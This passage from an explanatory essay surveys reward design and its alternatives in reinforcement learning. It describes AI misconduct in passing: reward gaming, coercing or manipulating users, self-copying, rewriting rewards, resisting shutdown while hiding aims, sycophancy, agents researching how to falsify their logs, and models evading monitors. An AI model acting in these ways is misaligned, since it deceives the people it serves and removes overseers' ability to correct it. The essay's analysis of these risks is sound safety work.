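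Risk aversion can break the fifth condition, because the best next move then depends on how lucky the agent has been so far. Bowling and colleagues note that adding the relevant history to the state can fix this. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

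Few of the failures in earlier sections came from these limits. A single reward can easily express finishing a boat race or writing a correct program. The designers used a different reward because the right one was too rare, took too much computation or didn't occur to them.

### Is maximising reward enough for intelligence?

Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it would need to recognise dirty dishes, remember where things go, and even persuade children to make less mess, so one reward would produce many abilities. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the dishes, the pets and the family. People therefore have to supply constraints from outside, and more of them as the robot becomes more capable.

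That is a strong objection to using the reward but a weak one to the claim about intelligence, because a robot that could carry out such a plan would be highly capable. Glukhov also argues that reward explains human behaviour poorly, since innovators and criminals persist in activities that pay badly on average. A defender can answer that people also seek fulfilment or status, but Glukhov replies that we then can't identify what they are maximising. The claim does risk becoming untestable for people, but it can be tested for artificial agents because someone wrote their reward.

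*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes reinforcement learning programs that went beyond human examples. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These results count against Glukhov's prediction that an agent trained on a single reward could improve an existing method of sending signals but never invent something like error-correcting codes. Glukhov's reason was that inventions are human creations.

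AlphaProof started from human data, so it doesn't show that reward is enough by itself. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, may provide a better test. Fortune (2026) reports that it aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that Ineffable is doing this without pre-training or human data.

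In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that agents maximise reward but argue that one number is not enough. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and social bonds, which matter over different timescales. An animal pursues many aims even if evolution selects only for reproduction. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward could produce knowledge, imitation and basic language, but argue that it could not produce the full range of human language or let an agent switch easily to new tasks.

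Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this and argued that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose three taxi policies score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 for safety and punctuality. If safety has weight $w$ and punctuality $1-w$, the totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weighting selects the balanced policy. A single reward could still select it by scoring each trip on the lower of its two scores, so the problem is with weighted sums rather than single rewards in general.

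Other preferences can't be represented by a single number. Putting safety first and using punctuality only to break ties violates Bowling's fourth condition, because no gain in punctuality makes up for even the smallest loss of safety. Silver and colleagues also argued that maximising one reward is the general problem, and that solving it would cover special cases such as multiple objectives. Vamplew and colleagues argue that multiple objectives are the general case, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

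### Rewards taken from the world and corrected by users

Silver and Sutton acknowledge in their 2025 paper that pursuing one fixed reward doesn't seem to give users an AI they can steer. They also think current methods rely too heavily on human judgement. An expert who rates a proposed cake recipe is guessing how the cake will taste, so an agent trained on the ratings can't discover recipes the expert would underrate. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened, such as how much someone enjoyed eating the cake, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material.

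Their proposal has two levels. Suppose a user asks an agent to improve their fitness. A neural network turns the request into a reward, for instance

$$R = w_1 \times \text{sleep} + w_2 \times \text{steps} - w_3 \times \text{resting heart rate}$$

The agent learns to maximise $R$. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the weights in $R$ or adds other measurements to increase that satisfaction. If the user reports exhaustion, the system might reduce the weight on steps. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of automatic learning.

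Like Eureka, the system searches for a good reward, but it uses the user's satisfaction instead of the designer's score. Silver and Sutton argue that people can then correct a bad reward by trial and error, for example before an agent told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

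Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way but thinks the safety plan would fail. Byrnes has three main objections:

- An agent can game every reward the system might choose. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Choosing cleverly among 100 measurements doesn't help if every combination is dangerous. The user's feedback isn't safe either, because a powerful agent could coerce or manipulate the user into giving it.
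- The agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on. It chooses plans by its own learned estimate of their value, which can be wrong for unfamiliar plans. Training would normally correct the estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or rewrite its reward.
- Trial and error works only while people can switch the agent off. An agent good enough at planning would treat being switched off or corrected as one more obstacle, and might hide its aims until nobody could stop it.

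Byrnes doesn't expect an agent trained mainly on its own experience to be kind by default. Byrnes thinks chatbots get much of their decent behaviour from imitating human text, and people care about others because of social instincts. The agent would have neither, unless someone worked out how to write a reward that produced them.

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update partly supports both sides. Users' feedback was easy to game, but OpenAI soon withdrew the update, which is the kind of correction Silver and Sutton have in mind. Nobody has tested the case that worries Byrnes most, an agent able to prevent the correction. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face researched ways to falsify their own logs, so the concern is no longer purely theoretical.

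In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answered that a system meant to support human well-being would change course once people showed distress. Silver added that much research was still needed and did not claim to have the answers. A defender could also argue that an agent learns its values while it is too weak to coerce anyone, and might keep them as it grows stronger. That argument depends on the values generalising well, which the coin and cheese experiments give little reason to assume.

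A commenter on the essay suggested that reward hacking might limit itself, because agents that fake their results are not very useful and companies would have to solve the problem before they could build extremely capable ones. Byrnes replied that a person could withhold the reward until the result was confirmed, for example when the money was in the bank. The agent could then be very profitable and still seize control of the reward once it was able to. This is a good reply, but it requires an agent that can learn from very rare rewards.

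Part of the disagreement is about what people should want. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI autonomy.

### Treating the written reward as a clue

The remaining proposals either change how the agent uses a reward or remove its reason to seek one. Novelty, empowerment and maximum occupancy objectives also replace the task reward, but they give the agent no reason to do any particular task.

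In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent doesn't take the written reward literally. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the training environment, and asks which true objectives would explain that choice:

$$P(\text{true objective} \mid \text{written reward}) \propto P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true objective}) \times P(\text{true objective})$$

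Suppose a designer trains a robot to cross grass and dirt, and doesn't think about lava because the training maps contain none. The written reward gives lava a value of 0, but any other value would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the robot can't infer from it what the designer thinks of lava. Later, the robot could save five steps, each with a reward of −1, by crossing lava. If lava might be worth 10, 0 or −10 with equal probability, the shortcut gains 5 on average but loses 5 in the worst case. An agent that maximised the average reward would still cross. The researchers therefore made their agent plan for bad cases, and it went around the lava.

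This approach depends less on specifying the exact reward and more on choosing the right list of possible objectives and the right assumption about the designer. It suits a reward that worked in training but left something out. It would not have helped with the racing boat, whose reward failed in the training environment itself. The demonstrations used small grid worlds, and the calculation takes a lot of computing because the agent has to consider how other rewards would have turned out. A cautious robot would also miss opportunities, since it would avoid unfamiliar gold as carefully as unfamiliar lava.

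### Leaving the agent uncertain about the objective

In an assistance game, the agent keeps learning what the person wants while it works. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced a version in 2016 called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the agent share a payoff based on the person's standards, which only the person knows. The agent starts with a range of possible standards, narrows it by watching the person's actions, and asks or waits when an answer could change its plan.

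The same researchers used a simple game to show why such an agent might let a person switch it off. Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the agent lets the person decide, and the person always permits good actions and stops bad ones, the average is 7. Deferring is better as long as the person decides wrongly less than 30% of the time. But if the agent is 95% sure the action is good, deferring is better only when the person decides wrongly less than 5% of the time.

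The agent becomes less willing to defer to a person as it grows more confident about what that person wants, which is harmless only if the confidence is justified. If the objectives it considers don't include the person's real aim, it may become confident in a false one and stop deferring. The designer no longer has to write the objective, but does have to specify which objectives the agent considers and how people's behaviour reflects what they want. The second task is hard because people make systematic mistakes.

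Early demonstrations of the method were small, but later ones are larger. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft without being told what they were building, and it reduced the number of actions they needed. A Minecraft house is still much easier to infer than what someone wants from a large program, and solving an assistance game takes far more computation than maximising a known reward. The agent also still maximises an objective, though it is uncertain what that objective is.

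### Keeping several rewards apart

Multi-objective training gives the agent a list of rewards instead of a total, so the designer can set a minimum for some and maximise another. In a common version, the program starts with a small penalty for falling below a minimum, raises it whenever the agent's average is too low, and lowers it when the average is above the minimum. The designer therefore has to choose only the minimum, not the size of the penalty. Alternatively, the agent can learn about each reward separately, which lets the designer change their importance later without starting training again. A dishwashing robot trained this way could adapt quickly if it moved to a canteen with no delicate glasses.

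Separate rewards can express goals that a single reward can't. In the two-room task, the designer could count red and blue presses separately and require at least one of each per round. Allowed policies score 1 and 1, and forbidden ones score 2 and 0 or 0 and 2. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a list of rewards can pick out almost any set of acceptable deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra range comes from giving up at least one of their five conditions.

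Vamplew and colleagues also favour separate rewards because they believe maximising one number makes harmful outcomes more likely. The method has worked on language models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot to be helpful while keeping a separate learned measure of harm within a limit.

Each reward on the list is still a proxy that the agent can game. Separating the rewards can help with what Pan and colleagues call wrong weights, but not with a wrong concept. For example, keeping average traffic speed as a separate reward would not make it measure commute time. Multi-objective training reduces the need to guess weights in advance, but the designer still has to choose the rewards and the limits.

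### Predicting without acting

Bengio and colleagues propose a larger change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and a second would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability. The system would be rewarded in training for accurate probabilities, regardless of the effects of its answers.

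Such a system could help scientists directly or act as a guardrail for an agent. Before each action, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. Suppose the risk is 0.1% under a theory with a 95% probability and 30% under a rival theory with a 5% probability. The weighted average is about 1.6%, so a 1% limit would block the action, even though the risk under the more probable theory is below the limit.

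This removes the need for a reward that covers everything people want, but someone still has to define harm and set the limit, which is a smaller task but not an easy one. An agent trained against the guardrail might learn which harmful actions the guardrail tends to miss, as models did with the monitors in Wong's experiments. A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and then carrying out the answer.

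The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report a trained system, so there is much less evidence for Scientist AI than for the other alternatives. Scientist AI's main drawback is that a predictor doesn't carry out tasks. A company that wants software written still needs an agent, and must also pay for the predictor that serves as its guardrail.

When a program can check the true objective, as in a board game or a formal proof, ordinary maximisation is the sensible choice and none of these methods is worth the extra effort. When one aim must not be traded off against another, a separate limit is the easiest addition and the best tested at scale. Making the agent uncertain about its objective is most useful when it will meet situations its designer never considered and someone can answer its questions. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues still applies to any fixed substitute for what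 people want, so these methods help most where they let new evidence change the objective.
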